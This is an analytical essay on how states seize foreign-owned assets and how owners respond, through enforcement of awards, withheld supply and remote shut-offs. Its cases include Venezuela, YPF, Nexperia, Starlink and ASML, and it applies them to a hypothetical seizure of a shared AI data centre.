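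A company that wins an arbitration award still has to collect it, and *sovereign immunity*, the protection that states enjoy in each other's courts, makes that hard. Immunity from suit usually does not apply if the state agreed to arbitrate or acted as a business. Immunity from execution, which protects a state's property from seizure, is stronger. A creditor can generally have a court seize only property that the state uses for commerce. Embassies, warships and central-bank reserves are normally out of reach. The assets of state-owned companies are usually out of reach too, because the law treats those companies as separate from the state.

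Creditors therefore look for a commercial asset in a country with independent courts, and Venezuela had one.

### Venezuela: 19 years and counting

Several companies accepted minority stakes in Venezuela in 2007, but ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips refused and left. ConocoPhillips lost two heavy-oil projects, Petrozuata and Hamaca, and the offshore Corocoro field. According to Offshore Energy's *Nearly $9 billion win for ConocoPhillips as Venezuela loses arbitration case*, ConocoPhillips brought its claim under a treaty between Venezuela and the Netherlands. Although it is an American company, it could use the treaty because it had invested through Dutch subsidiaries.

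The tribunal found in 2013 that the expropriation was unlawful, and in 2019 it set the compensation at $8.5 billion. Venezuela's later challenge failed. Argus Media reports that the award carries compound interest of 5.5% a year. If interest has run since 2019, the debt reached about $13 billion by the end of 2026.

Conoco has not collected any of it. It did better with a second award, of about $2 billion, against Venezuela's state oil company, PDVSA, for breach of contract. In May 2018 Conoco obtained court orders over PDVSA's storage terminals and oil in the Dutch Caribbean. Because PDVSA needed the terminals every day for its exports, it agreed within months to pay. It paid a little more than $700 million and then stopped.

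The largest target is Citgo, an American oil refiner that PDVSA owns. Cleary Gottlieb's *What Remains of Venezuela's Bilateral Investment Treaty Network* traces the pursuit of Citgo to Crystallex, a Canadian mining company with its own award against Venezuela. Crystallex persuaded American judges that the Venezuelan government controlled PDVSA so completely that the two counted as one, which allowed it to pursue the shares of Citgo's parent company. Other creditors followed, and Fortune (2026) reports that their claims total roughly $20 billion, more than half of which Conoco holds.

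In November 2025, after eight years of litigation, a Delaware judge chose a $5.89 billion bid for Citgo shares, which would cover less than a third of the claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elliott Affiliate's $6 Billion Citgo-Shares Bid Wins Auction* (2025). A year later the sale had still not closed. It needs US Treasury approval, and an appeal is pending. On 30 November 2026 Gold Reserve, another mining company with a claim, asked the judge to cancel the sale and consider its own $12.13 billion offer, according to The Rio Times' *Miner Asks US Court to Reopen Citgo Auction* (2026). Citgo's profits have risen sharply since the first bid.

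Even a creditor that wins in court may have to wait for the government of the country where the asset is to allow enforcement. Some holders of PDVSA bonds have a separate claim on Citgo shares. The Rio Times' *US Delays Bondholder Seizure of Citgo* (2026) reports that the US Treasury has repeatedly postponed the date when they may enforce it, most recently to 18 December 2026.

Conoco is still trying to collect its $8.5 billion award against Venezuela in other countries. On 4 December 2026 a Singapore court rejected Venezuela's immunity defence (Simson 2026, *Venezuela Must Face ConocoPhillips $8.5B Enforcement Suit*). The enforcement case can now continue, but Conoco would still have to find Venezuelan property in Singapore that the court can take.

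Exxon's claim was smaller. In 2014 a tribunal awarded it about $1.6 billion, but a later panel annulled part of that. A new award in 2023 gave it about $985 million, which Venezuela has not paid. Even so, Exxon signed a preliminary agreement in November 2026 to look at new oil projects in Venezuela, ten months after American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro. NPR's *Oil giant ExxonMobil left Venezuela years ago. Now it's considering a return* (2026) notes that such agreements are usually not binding. Orinoco Tribune, an outlet sympathetic to the former government, reports in *ExxonMobil Eyes Return to Venezuela Under Post-US-Bombing Hydrocarbons Framework* that the agreement does not mention the unpaid award.

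Conoco has taken a harder line. World Oil's *ConocoPhillips seeks Venezuela compensation before resuming drilling* (2026) reports that Conoco's chief executive, Ryan Lance, said in February that the company was focused on recovering what Venezuela owes it. Companies' threat never to invest again after a seizure is weaker if some of them return without being paid.

### Argentina: one settlement and one reversal

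In 2012 Argentina took 51% of YPF from Repsol. Repsol claimed about $10.5 billion and threatened to sue companies that worked with YPF. Argentina wanted foreign partners to develop its shale oil and gas, and in 2014 it settled by giving Repsol bonds worth about $5 billion. Repsol got about half of its claim in two years, which is fast for a dispute of this size.

YPF's minority shareholders fared worse. The company's bylaws required anyone who took control to offer to buy out the other shareholders, but Argentina made no offer. The Petersen companies had borrowed to buy their shares and relied on dividends to repay the loans. When Argentina's takeover ended the dividends, the companies went bankrupt. Burford Capital, a firm that pays for lawsuits in return for a share of the proceeds, bought most of their claim. According to Letters Blogatory's *Case of the day*, a US appeals court refused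 Argentina immunity in 2018, and the case went to trial.

In 2023 Judge Loretta Preska ordered Argentina to pay $16.1 billion to Petersen and a second investor, Eton Park. She later ordered it to hand over its YPF shares as part of the payment. In March 2026 the appeals court reversed the judgment by two votes to one. With interest, the judgment had by then grown to more than $18 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Argentina Gets $16 Billion US Judgment Tossed on Appeal* (2026). SGR Law's *Second Circuit Vacates US$16.1 Billion Petersen Judgment Against Argentina* notes that the reversal also voided the order to hand over the shares.

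Both sides had agreed that Argentine law governed YPF's bylaws. Buenos Aires Herald's *YPF case* reports that the court held that Argentina's expropriation law ruled out the claim. The investors could sue in an American court, but the promise they relied on was governed by the law of the state that broke it. The shared data centre from the first section would avoid this weakness if it were governed by a treaty under international law rather than a contract under the host's law.

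The case is not quite over. Burford asked the US Supreme Court to hear it on 30 September 2026. Preska formally vacated her judgment in October (MercoPress, *Argentina awaits the Supreme Court after the YPF case is closed*, 2026), and in December Argentina and YPF urged the Supreme Court not to take the case (Simson, *Argentina Says YPF Case Raises No Issue For High Court*, 2026). The court accepts about 80 of the 7,000 to 8,000 petitions it receives each term (Infobae, *Burford presentó un recurso ante la Corte Suprema de EEUU*, 2026). Burford has cut its valuation of its stake from $1.7 billion to about $100 million. The investors have also started a treaty claim at ICSID, 14 years after the takeover (Law360, *Ex-YPF Investors Take Argentina To ICSID Over 2012 Seizure*).

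| Claim | Taken | Award, judgment or settlement | Received by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conoco, treaty claim | 2007 | $8.5 billion (2019) | Nothing |
| Conoco, contract claim | 2007 | About $2 billion (2018) | A little over $700 million |
| Exxon, treaty claim | 2007 | About $985 million (2023) | Nothing |
| Repsol | 2012 | About $5 billion (2014) | All of it, in bonds |
| Petersen and Eton Park | 2012 | $16.1 billion (2023), reversed in 2026 | Nothing |

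Repsol and Conoco got money when they could threaten something that the state or its oil company needed at the time. The size of an award is a poor predictor of how much its holder will collect.

### Russia's temporary managers and Europe's frozen reserves

A decree that President Putin signed in April 2023 lets the state put the Russian businesses of owners from "unfriendly" countries under temporary management. The foreign companies remain the legal owners, but the managers answer to the Russian state. The first businesses affected were the power companies of Finland's Fortum and Germany's Uniper. In July 2023 Putin added the Russian business of the French food company Danone, and Baltika, the Russian brewer that belonged to Denmark's Carlsberg.

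Danone and Carlsberg both sold to Russian buyers in 2024, when Russia required sellers from countries it deemed unfriendly to accept no more than half the appraised value. An owner who sells voluntarily has a weaker case for compensation than one whose property is seized outright. Russia can also reverse a seizure, as it did in March 2025 when Putin returned the Italian heater maker Ariston's Russian business, so owners have a reason to stay quiet in the hope of getting their property back.

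Moscow justified the decree as a response to Western measures against Russian property, and Western governments have blocked far more Russian property than Russia has taken from their companies. Days after the invasion of Ukraine, the EU, the United States and their allies blocked about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. About €210 billion of this is in the EU, most of it at Euroclear, a Brussels company that holds securities for banks and governments.

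Russia still has title to the reserves but cannot use them. Immunity from execution would probably stop a private creditor from attaching them, but it did not stop the EU, which blocked their use through sanctions without needing a court judgment. The institutions holding the money obey European law, so the custody argument from the first section works against Russia here.

The EU has been more careful about taking Russia's frozen reserves. Since 2024 it has sent Ukraine most of the profits that Euroclear makes on them. In December 2025 EU leaders dropped a plan to use the reserves to back a large loan to Ukraine and chose to borrow €90 billion on the markets instead, largely because Belgium feared lawsuits and retaliation. Moscow could retaliate by seizing the billions of euros that Euroclear's clients have stuck in Russia.

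That same month the EU replaced the rule that kept the reserves frozen with a ban that has no end date. Until then, all member states had to renew the sanctions every six months, so any one government could have released the money by refusing. Designers of AI authorization schemes face the same choice, because a permission that lapses unless everyone renews it gives each member a veto.

### When does a seizure pay?

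These cases suggest a simple condition. A seizure pays for the host if

**V > I + R + D**

- **V** is the value of what the host takes, given how well it can run it.
- **I** is the future investment that it loses.
- **R** is the cost of retaliation, such as sanctions, frozen assets or force.
- **D** is the damages that it expects to pay, which may be much less than the award.

Suppose the host of the five-country data centre is considering seizing it. The other members have paid $4 billion toward the site. After a seizure, their engineers would leave and spare parts would run short, so the host expects to get only $3 billion of value from their share. It would also lose planned investment worth $1.5 billion to it, and it expects sanctions to cost it $1 billion.

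The others would also win an award of $4 billion. At Conoco's interest rate of 5.5%, the award grows to $6.8 billion in ten years. If the host expects to pay half of that after ten years, and discounts future costs at 8% a year, the award costs it $1.6 billion today. The total cost is $4.1 billion, so the host does not seize the site.

| Billions of dollars | Host expects to pay half | Host never pays | Small chance of a decisive lead |
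|---|---|---|---|
| Value taken (V) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| Lost investment (I) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Retaliation (R) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Damages paid (D) | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Gain from seizing | −1.1 | +0.5 | +3.9 |

In the second column the award is the same size, but the host expects to treat it as Venezuela has so far treated Conoco's treaty award, so the seizure becomes profitable.

The last column changes only the value of the data centre. Suppose the host thinks there is a 5% chance that a few months of sole control would give it a lead in AI worth $100 billion. That adds $5 billion to V, and the seizure pays by a wide margin. It would still pay if the chance were just over 1%. The $100 billion figure is arbitrary, but Forethought's scenario of a project that could automate most of the economy implies a far larger one.

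A host may also expect a smaller penalty for seizing AI hardware. Conoco waited 12 years for its award, and the first Russian settlements with the aircraft lessors took about 17 months. A host that expects to be much stronger within a year may doubt that anyone will be able to make it pay.

But the partners can make the same calculation. If they believe the stakes are this high, they may retaliate much harder than they would over an oilfield, perhaps with force, so R rises with V. They may also act first, which could make the host more anxious to move early.

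The condition also assumes that the host carefully weighs gains against losses. Iran's government accepted the collapse of its oil exports because it valued control of the industry for its own sake. Many of Kennedy's 28 governments had similar motives. A state that its partners have already cut off has less to lose, as Russia did when it kept the leased aircraft. Retaliation can also be fast and expensive without changing a government's mind. Russia lost the use of about $300 billion within days of invading Ukraine but continued the war.

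## What happens when a company's headquarters and its factory obey different governments?

In the cases so far, the state that took the property had all of it on its own territory. But in the dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia, two states each host half of a production line, and neither half works well without the other.

Nexperia makes simple chips, such as transistors and diodes, for cars and consumer electronics. It is based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen and was once part of Philips. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

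Factories in Hamburg and Manchester make Nexperia's wafers, the silicon discs that carry the chips. Plants in Asia then cut the wafers into individual chips, which they package and test. The most important of these plants is in Dongguan, in southern China. The head of Nexperia's Chinese unit says about 70% of the company's shipments came from Dongguan before the dispute. Reuters instead gives that figure as the share of Nexperia's European-made chips that the company packages in China.

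### How the company split

The United States put Wingtech, Nexperia's owner, on an export blacklist in December 2024. According to Dutch News' *US officials had warned about "problematic" Nexperia in June* (2025), American officials warned the Dutch government in June 2025 that Nexperia could lose access to the American market if its chief executive, Wingtech founder Zhang Xuezheng, stayed in the job. On 29 September the US extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, which included Nexperia.

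The Dutch government acted the next day under the Goods Availability Act, a law it had last used in 1952. It barred Nexperia for a year from moving parts of the business or dismissing executives without permission. The government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) says the government acted because Zhang had improperly transferred money, technology and other assets to a foreign entity.

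China answered on 4 October by banning exports of finished Nexperia chips from its territory.

Meanwhile, some of Nexperia's directors had gone to the Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that hears disputes about how companies are run. On 7 October the court suspended Zhang. According to NL Times, one of its concerns was that Nexperia had bought $200 million of wafers from a Chinese sister company when it needed only about $75 million.

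The court also transferred the votes on all but one of Nexperia's shares to an administrator. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, published with a later ruling, explains that this was not an expropriation because Wingtech's holding company still owns the shares.

So under Dutch law, new people controlled headquarters, which controlled the Chinese companies. The Chinese managers disagreed. The Standard's *Nexperia tells Chinese staff to ignore orders from Dutch HQ* reports that the managers told staff they could refuse any outside instruction not authorised by the local company's legal representative, even if it came through Outlook or Teams.

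Nexperia's headquarters says in its *Update on company developments* (2025) that the Chinese managers took the companies' official seals, opened their own bank accounts, told customers to pay into them and refused to pay for wafers. People in the Chinese companies claimed that headquarters had stopped their salaries, which headquarters denied. These are the parties' own claims, but in February 2026 the court also found that a rift between the Chinese divisions and the rest of the company had severely disrupted production.

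On 26 October 2025 headquarters stopped sending wafers to Dongguan. It blamed unpaid bills, and the Chinese unit disputed this.

### Which pressure worked first

China's export ban took effect much faster than the wafer halt. By early November, some Nexperia chips that normally cost a few Chinese cents were selling for two or three yuan, according to a source quoted in the Reuters report *Nexperia suspends wafer shipments, citing lack of payment* (Malay Mail, 2025). Carmakers ran short of these parts, which they could not quickly buy elsewhere, and Honda had to stop making some of its cars.

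After President Trump met Xi Jinping at the end of October, Beijing began allowing exports of the chips again. On 19 November, seven weeks after issuing his order, the Dutch minister suspended it and described China's steps as a show of goodwill. The shortage probably hastened his decision, though the wider trade deal between Washington and Beijing also influenced it.

The company stayed divided after the minister suspended his order. He had no power over the court's measures, so Zhang remained suspended and the administrator kept the votes. The Chinese managers did not resume taking instructions from Nijmegen.

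### How Dongguan replaced the wafers

A week after the halt, the Chinese unit told customers that it had already found new wafer suppliers and could deliver "through the end of the year and beyond", according to CCPIT's *Nexperia's China unit pledges stable chip supply despite Dutch headwinds* (2025), published by a Chinese trade-promotion body. The unit's head later described a slower process in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026):

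| Time | Step | Months after the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2025 | The unit starts looking for other wafers | 0–2 |
| End of March 2026 | It brings in a process for larger, 12-inch wafers with Chinese manufacturers | 5 |
| July and August 2026 | It reaches "risk production", the first output before a process has passed all its tests | 8–10 |
| End of 2026 (forecast) | Its three main product lines use only Chinese suppliers | 14 |

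The Chinese unit still had wafers and finished chips in stock, enough for several months by headquarters' estimate in November 2025. Both sides had a reason to say the stock was sufficient, since headquarters wanted to blame the unit for late deliveries and the unit wanted to calm its customers. Headquarters' statements also conflict. In a letter to customers it dated the halt to 26 October, but in its November update it claimed to have supplied wafers throughout October.

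The unit's shipments suggest how far the stock stretched. Caixin's *Wingtech Chair Vows to Regain Control of Nexperia After 100-Day Standoff* (2026) puts them at more than 11 billion chips after 15 October. Nexperia normally ships about 110 billion a year, and 70% of that over the 12 weeks to the article's publication would be about 18 billion, which suggests the unit was still shipping roughly 60% of the normal amount. The estimate is rough because the 11 billion figure comes from an AI-generated summary on Caixin's site.

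The replacement may be better than the original in one respect, because a 12-inch wafer yields 2.2 to 2.5 times as many chips as an 8-inch one. The unit's head says this let it cut some prices without losing profit.

The recovery was still incomplete in September 2026. The Dongguan plant was "gradually recovering production", in Yicai's words, and the Wuxi plant was making only trial runs of models that had come from Malaysia and the Philippines. Industry insiders told Yicai that competitors had probably taken some of the unit's customers. The unit's chief executive, John Chang, claimed in the state newspaper China Daily that local production was approaching 100% (*Dutch chip firm assets frozen by China court*, 2026), but no independent source has confirmed this. Carmakers normally retest a chip when its wafers come from a new factory, which could delay sales even after output recovers.

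Headquarters, by contrast, had wafers but too few places to package them. It sold some wafers directly to customers and began expanding in Malaysia and the Philippines. In November 2026 it was still adding capacity there and with outside manufacturers.

### What each side could do with what it held

| Party | What it held | What this allowed | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wingtech | Title to Nexperia's shares | Sue in Chinese courts as the injured owner | Vote, or restore Zhang |
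| Headquarters and the court-appointed officials | The votes, the patents and trademarks, the European factories | Withhold wafers, enforce patents in Europe, look for investors | Direct the Chinese plants or see their accounts |
| The Chinese units | The plants, the staff and, according to headquarters, the seals | Keep shipping, collect payments, choose new suppliers | Get wafers from Hamburg or Manchester |
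| The Dutch government | Legal power over a Dutch company | Forbid transfers out of Europe | Make Dongguan deliver |
| The Chinese government | Control of the border | Stop exports of finished chips | Give Wingtech back its votes |

Wingtech owns Nexperia and, according to the court-appointed officials, also controls the Chinese units, yet it has been badly hurt. Its auditor could not verify 57% of its assets, mostly because they are held by Nexperia companies that Wingtech cannot access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026). Its revenue fell 93% in the first nine months of 2026, although part of that drop probably reflects its sale of a large phone and laptop assembly business.

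Both sides have since gone to their home courts. In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia and three of its executives in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion). In August the court there froze 2.14 billion yuan of assets until August 2029, mainly headquarters' shares in the Chinese companies. Headquarters replied that it had no control over those companies anyway. The freeze matters more for a settlement, because nobody can sell or divide the Chinese companies until it expires or the court lifts it.

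On 2 November 2026 two courts issued opposing orders, each of little help to its winner in the other country. The Dongguan court barred several Nexperia companies and managers from selling shares, patents or other assets, with fines of 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) a day, according to ABC Color's *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia* (2026). A court in The Hague barred the Chinese unit from using a Chinese judgment inside the EU to limit Nexperia's patent rights, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

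Nine days later the Enterprise Chamber went further and ordered Wingtech to drop two of its claims in Dongguan. Wingtech says most breaches carry a fine of €5 million each or per day, up to €300 million in total. It plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China. But it still owns shares in a Dutch company, so a Dutch court probably has assets it can collect from.

The same ruling let the court-appointed officials ask investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake in Nexperia. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports conflicting accounts of the officials' plans. Wingtech says they proposed a "Two Circles" structure, in which it would keep the Chinese companies and outside investors would control the rest. It calls this expropriation. The officials say they are not seeking to split Nexperia and are not currently preparing to sell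 a majority stake. If Wingtech's account is right, the proposal would turn the division of custody into a division of legal ownership.

### Arm China and the company seal

Five years before the Nexperia dispute, a dismissed manager showed how much power a Chinese company seal can give its holder. In 2018 Arm, a British company that designs processors for most of the world's smartphones, sold 51% of its Chinese business to a group of investors. In June 2020 the board of the joint venture, Arm China, voted seven to one to dismiss its chief executive, Allen Wu, over alleged conflicts of interest. Wu denied wrongdoing and stayed in his post.

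He could do so because he held the company seal and was the company's registered legal representative. In China a sealed document generally binds the company, and the legal representative can act in its name. Registering a successor normally required sealed documents, which Wu would not provide. He continued to run the company for almost two years after the board dismissed him.

Wu's seal had worked only as long as officials accepted it. That ended in April 2022, when the authorities in Shenzhen registered a new legal representative. The board could then take over the company with a new seal. SoftBank, Arm's Japanese owner, was eager to settle the matter because it wanted to list Arm on the stock market and needed reliable accounts from China.

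Arm had advantages that Nexperia's headquarters lacks. Arm's main Chinese partner also wanted Wu out, and the government had no strong reason to protect him. Removing him still took 22 months, and when Arm listed in 2023, it warned investors that it still did not control Arm China, which brought in about a quarter of its revenue.

### How long withheld supply hurts

If the other side's stock of a withheld part lasts *S* months and a substitute takes *T* months to arrive, the withholding hurts it for *T − S* months. For Dongguan, *T* was eight to ten months. If "several months" of stock means about four, the wafer halt had its full effect for four to six months. Even then the plant may have kept running, since the unit could ration what it had.

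The result depends heavily on the product. Nexperia's chips are simple, and China has other factories that can make wafers for them. Egypt replaced the Suez Canal pilots even faster because their skill was easy to teach. The most advanced AI chips come from far fewer makers, so *T* would probably be much longer.

Withholding supply also harms the supplier. Headquarters lost the plant that handled most of its shipments and gave the Chinese unit an urgent reason to replace European wafers. It is now suing Wingtech, Zhang and two Chinese units for $2 billion, partly for building a separate, competing supply chain. They might have built one anyway, but threatening to halt wafers will have little effect once the Chinese supply chain is complete.

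Suppose the partners in the five-country data centre make its spare parts. The host has four months of parts in store and needs ten months to find another source. If the partners stop deliveries on the day the soldiers arrive, the host has enough parts for the first four months and then none for six. That would hurt a host that wants to run the site for years, but it would do little to deter one that expects to gain a decisive lead in the first three months. The partners could shorten the delay by allowing fewer spare parts on site, but then an ordinary late delivery could leave chips idle for everyone.

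## Can an owner switch off equipment after it has been taken?

Nexperia's headquarters could withhold wafers from the Dongguan plant but could not stop the machines inside it. Owners and makers of some other equipment can stop it in one of three ways.

A *lock command* is a message that makes a machine's own software keep the machine from starting. It works within seconds of reaching the machine, which must be online when the owner sends it or go online later. Whoever runs the machine's online account, usually the dealer or the manufacturer, decides whether to lock it. A thief who disconnects the machine before the message arrives can keep using it offline.

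A *withheld service* is one the machine constantly needs from outside, such as a satellite signal. The machine becomes useless as soon as it loses the service, so taking the machine offline doesn't help the thief. The provider decides whether to cut off the service, although a government may pressure it.

*Withheld maintenance* requires no connection to the machine. The maker stops supplying parts, engineers and updates, and the machine runs until something wears out, which can take weeks or decades. The maker and its government can withhold only the supplies they control, so anyone who sells second-hand parts can undo some of the effect.

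In the five-country data centre, the host controls the cables entering the building and can cut them before the soldiers go in, so an order to lock the chips might never arrive. A chip that needed regular permission from outside would be harder for the host to keep running, because cutting the cables would also cut off the permission.

### The farm machines from Melitopol

Russian troops occupied Melitopol, in southern Ukraine, in March 2022. *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, a CNN report by Fylyppov and Lister, describes how the troops emptied a John Deere dealership there. They first took two combine harvesters, a tractor and a seeder, then everything else over the next few weeks. The 27 machines were worth nearly $5 million in total. GPS signals showed that some went only to a nearby village, but others went more than 700 miles to Chechnya, in southern Russia, where the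 thieves reportedly found that the harvesters would not start.

CNN's account of what happened in Chechnya comes from one contact in Melitopol, whom it did not name for safety reasons. The contact was a long way from the harvesters, and the report doesn't explain how they knew the thieves had failed to start them. According to the German broadcaster DW, the Swedish manufacturer Väderstad, which made some of the stolen machinery, commented on the dealer's Facebook posts that the machines had been remotely locked. This supports the claim that someone sent a lock command, but not that the lock kept the thieves from using the machines. DTN's *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted* (2022), from the American farm press, adds only that the big manufacturers had not answered its questions by publication.

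CNN's contact also said that the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock. According to DW, some experts thought the lock could be bypassed, and some American farmers already used pirated Ukrainian copies of John Deere's software to get around the company's repair limits. All these reports date from the spring of 2022, so they don't show whether the machines were later made to work.

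Even if the lock held, it did not prevent the theft or return the equipment to the dealer. The thieves could still sell the harvesters for parts.

### Starlink terminals in Russian hands

SpaceX runs Starlink, an internet service that connects small ground terminals to satellites. Ukraine's army has relied on it since 2022. Starlink has never officially been on sale in Russia, but in 2024 reports emerged that Russian troops were using terminals imported through third countries, according to Kolomychenko (2026), in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia’s Military?*. Russia mostly smuggled these terminals rather than seizing them, but as after a seizure, Russian units had the terminals while SpaceX still controlled the satellites.

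By the end of 2025 those units were fitting terminals to attack drones. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) describes strikes in January on Ukrainian supply routes up to 100 kilometres behind the front.

SpaceX could not switch off the service across the war zone without also cutting off Ukrainian units, which used the same kind of terminal. Instead, SpaceX and the Ukrainian government set up a whitelist on which Ukrainians registered their terminals, and SpaceX blocked every other terminal in the country. SpaceX also began cutting off terminals that moved faster than 90 kilometres per hour, to stop Russia from using them on drones.

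*Russians cut off from the Starlink system*, published by the Warsaw research institute OSW, dates the cut-off to 5 February 2026. The Institute for the Study of War gives 1 February, perhaps because SpaceX introduced the measures in stages. Some Ukrainian units that had not registered in time also lost service.

After the terminals were blocked, Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said Russian units had "lost all control" and assaults had stopped in many places, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). A source in Ukraine's General Staff said only that there were fewer attacks in some areas. Both had an interest in presenting the measure as a success.

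Analysts outside the Ukrainian government saw a smaller effect. OSW reports that Russian forces had to rely mainly on traditional communications for several days. The Institute for the Study of War concluded on 23 February that the block was already weakening Russia's long-range strikes on supply lines but was unlikely to end them. Kolomychenko, writing the same day, expected the block to cause inconvenience and inefficiency but no collapse of command.

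Fakti.bg's *Satellite War* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report from May that Ukraine had regained about 400 square kilometres after the cut-off. The loss of Starlink may well have contributed, but many other things affected the outcome of three months of fighting. Russia had also caused some of its army's communication problems. On 10 February its internet censor began slowing Telegram, a messaging app that many Russian units used to share coordinates and drone video, although officials later postponed the slowdown in the war zone.

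Russian troops complained of mass Starlink disruption on 5 February, although the Kremlin has repeatedly claimed that its soldiers do not use the network. They soon looked for ways back on. Kolomychenko describes attempts to recruit Ukrainian citizens to register smuggled terminals, so a whitelist's effectiveness depends on how well registrations are checked.

Russia also looked for substitutes. On 9 February, four days after OSW's date for the cut-off, Beskrestnov said Russia had begun mass deliveries of terminals for its own Yamal and Express satellites. Drone units made more use of mesh networks, in which devices pass signals to one another. These replacements were worse than Starlink. Yamal and Express satellites orbit much higher, so their connections respond more slowly.

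Russia took longer to field a closer equivalent to Starlink. It launched satellites for a low-orbit network called Rassvet in March and July 2026. By November it was using them for military communications over Ukraine, according to Ukrainian military intelligence (Flynn, 2026, *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine*, Reuters). A Ukrainian intelligence official said the network was still too small for continuous coverage.

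The formula from the Nexperia case, *T − S*, helps explain why withholding a service can hurt so quickly. Dongguan had months of wafers in stock, but nobody can stockpile a satellite signal, so *S* is zero. *T* depends on how good the substitute has to be. Russia needed about four days to start deploying a poor substitute and about nine months to start using a better one.

SpaceX's cut-off also came late, about two years after reports of Russian use began circulating and only after drones with Starlink had begun hitting targets deep inside Ukraine. Being able to switch off equipment quickly matters little if the people in charge take years to do it, or to work out which devices to switch off.

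### Machines that need their makers

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Its largest customer for them is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. In 2024, Bloomberg's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment* reported that both companies had ways to disable the machines in Taiwan if China invaded. It also reported that ASML had reassured Dutch officials about this, and that the Dutch government had simulated an invasion to assess the risk.

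Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. Nobody has tested the shut-off in a real seizure. It is a lock command, like the one for the shared data centre. An invading army, or damage from the fighting, might cut the factory's connection before the command arrived.

Withholding maintenance would be a second defence. An EUV machine produces light by firing a laser at drops of molten tin, and the tin gradually dirties the mirror that collects the light. Engineers must service the machine regularly with parts that ASML controls. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, argued in 2022 that an invader could not operate the company's factories because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers for materials, parts and software. His argument is plausible, but TSMC had an interest in discouraging an invasion.

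Iran's F-14 fighters show that a determined owner can manage for a long time without the maker. Iran ordered 80 from the American company Grumman in the 1970s and had received 79 by the revolution of 1979. American technicians then left, and the United States stopped supplying parts. Iran had bought the aircraft legally, so this was a case of a supplier cutting off a customer after a change of government.

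Iran nevertheless flew F-14s throughout its war with Iraq from 1980 to 1988. In February 1985, nearly six years after support ended, about 25 flew over Tehran in a parade, roughly a third of the number delivered. That share is a poor guide to how many could fly on an ordinary day, because air forces prepare for parades and Iran had lost some aircraft in the war. Iran kept its remaining planes flying with parts it took from other F-14s, smuggled in or made itself, much as Russian airlines have done with their leased aircraft. When it ran short of the F-14's long-range missiles, it tried adapting a ground-launched one.

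The US Navy retired its F-14s in 2006. A year later the Pentagon stopped selling surplus F-14 parts because it feared they would reach Iran. Iran still had some of the fighters in June 2025, when Israel said it had destroyed two on the ground.

Iran could accept a shrinking fleet because a few working fighters were still useful to it. Making an advanced chip, however, takes hundreds of steps, and one missing machine can stop production. Withholding maintenance therefore works best when whoever seized the equipment needs every part of a system to work and few outsiders can supply spares.

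### When the supplier cuts off a lawful customer

A switch that can turn off stolen equipment can also turn off equipment that the holder paid for. Ukraine learned this eight months after SpaceX's whitelist helped it against Russia.

Ukrainian forces guide their faster drones through Starshield, the military-grade version of Starlink. Germany was paying for the service under a contract that ran until April 2027, according to sources cited in *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) by the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi. Special accounts exempted military users from the speed limit that SpaceX had introduced against Russian drones.

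Overnight on 13–14 October 2026, Ukrainian drones flying above about 160 kilometres per hour began to lose their connection, and some units lost it at around 75 kilometres per hour. Ukraine had received no warning. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk shifts the blame for throttling Starshield in Ukraine* reports that drones worth millions of dollars drifted until they crashed.

On 24 October the Ukrainian defence ministry said that connections were again stable above 400 kilometres per hour, according to Krasnolutska's *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after disruptions to military ops*. The limit returned in November. By the end of that month it reportedly applied only over Russian-occupied territory, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026). The limit barely affected ground units with stationary terminals, but it disrupted drones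 that attack Russian supply lines and interceptors that chase Russia's fast attack drones.

Nobody has admitted to making the decision. SpaceX at first told Ukrainian officers that it was a technical error. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (Banco and Slattery, 2026) cites sources for the claim in its title, while The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk had ordered the slowdown. President Trump denied ordering it, and the Journal reported that he had asked Musk to end it. In November Musk said he had no control over Starshield, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government could not direct a private company. Officially, SpaceX operates Starshield and the Pentagon controls it. According to an American government source cited in the Hindustan Times article, the October decision bypassed the Pentagon, and SpaceX partly restored the service only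 after the Pentagon sent it a notice of non-compliance.

Musk had given a reason in October, writing that Ukraine had broken Starlink's terms of service by using a civilian system for offensive drone strikes, and that this "loophole" was now closed. *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes* (Silverman, 2026) quotes the published terms, under which Starlink is "not designed or intended for use with or in offensive or defensive weaponry". But those terms cover the commercial service, and Ukraine was using the military one. Ukrainian officials disputed his claim (ABC News, *Ukraine disputes Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms of service*, 2026).

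The confusion over who was responsible also hurt Ukraine. A customer needs to know who made a decision before it can choose whether to bargain with the supplier or appeal to a government.

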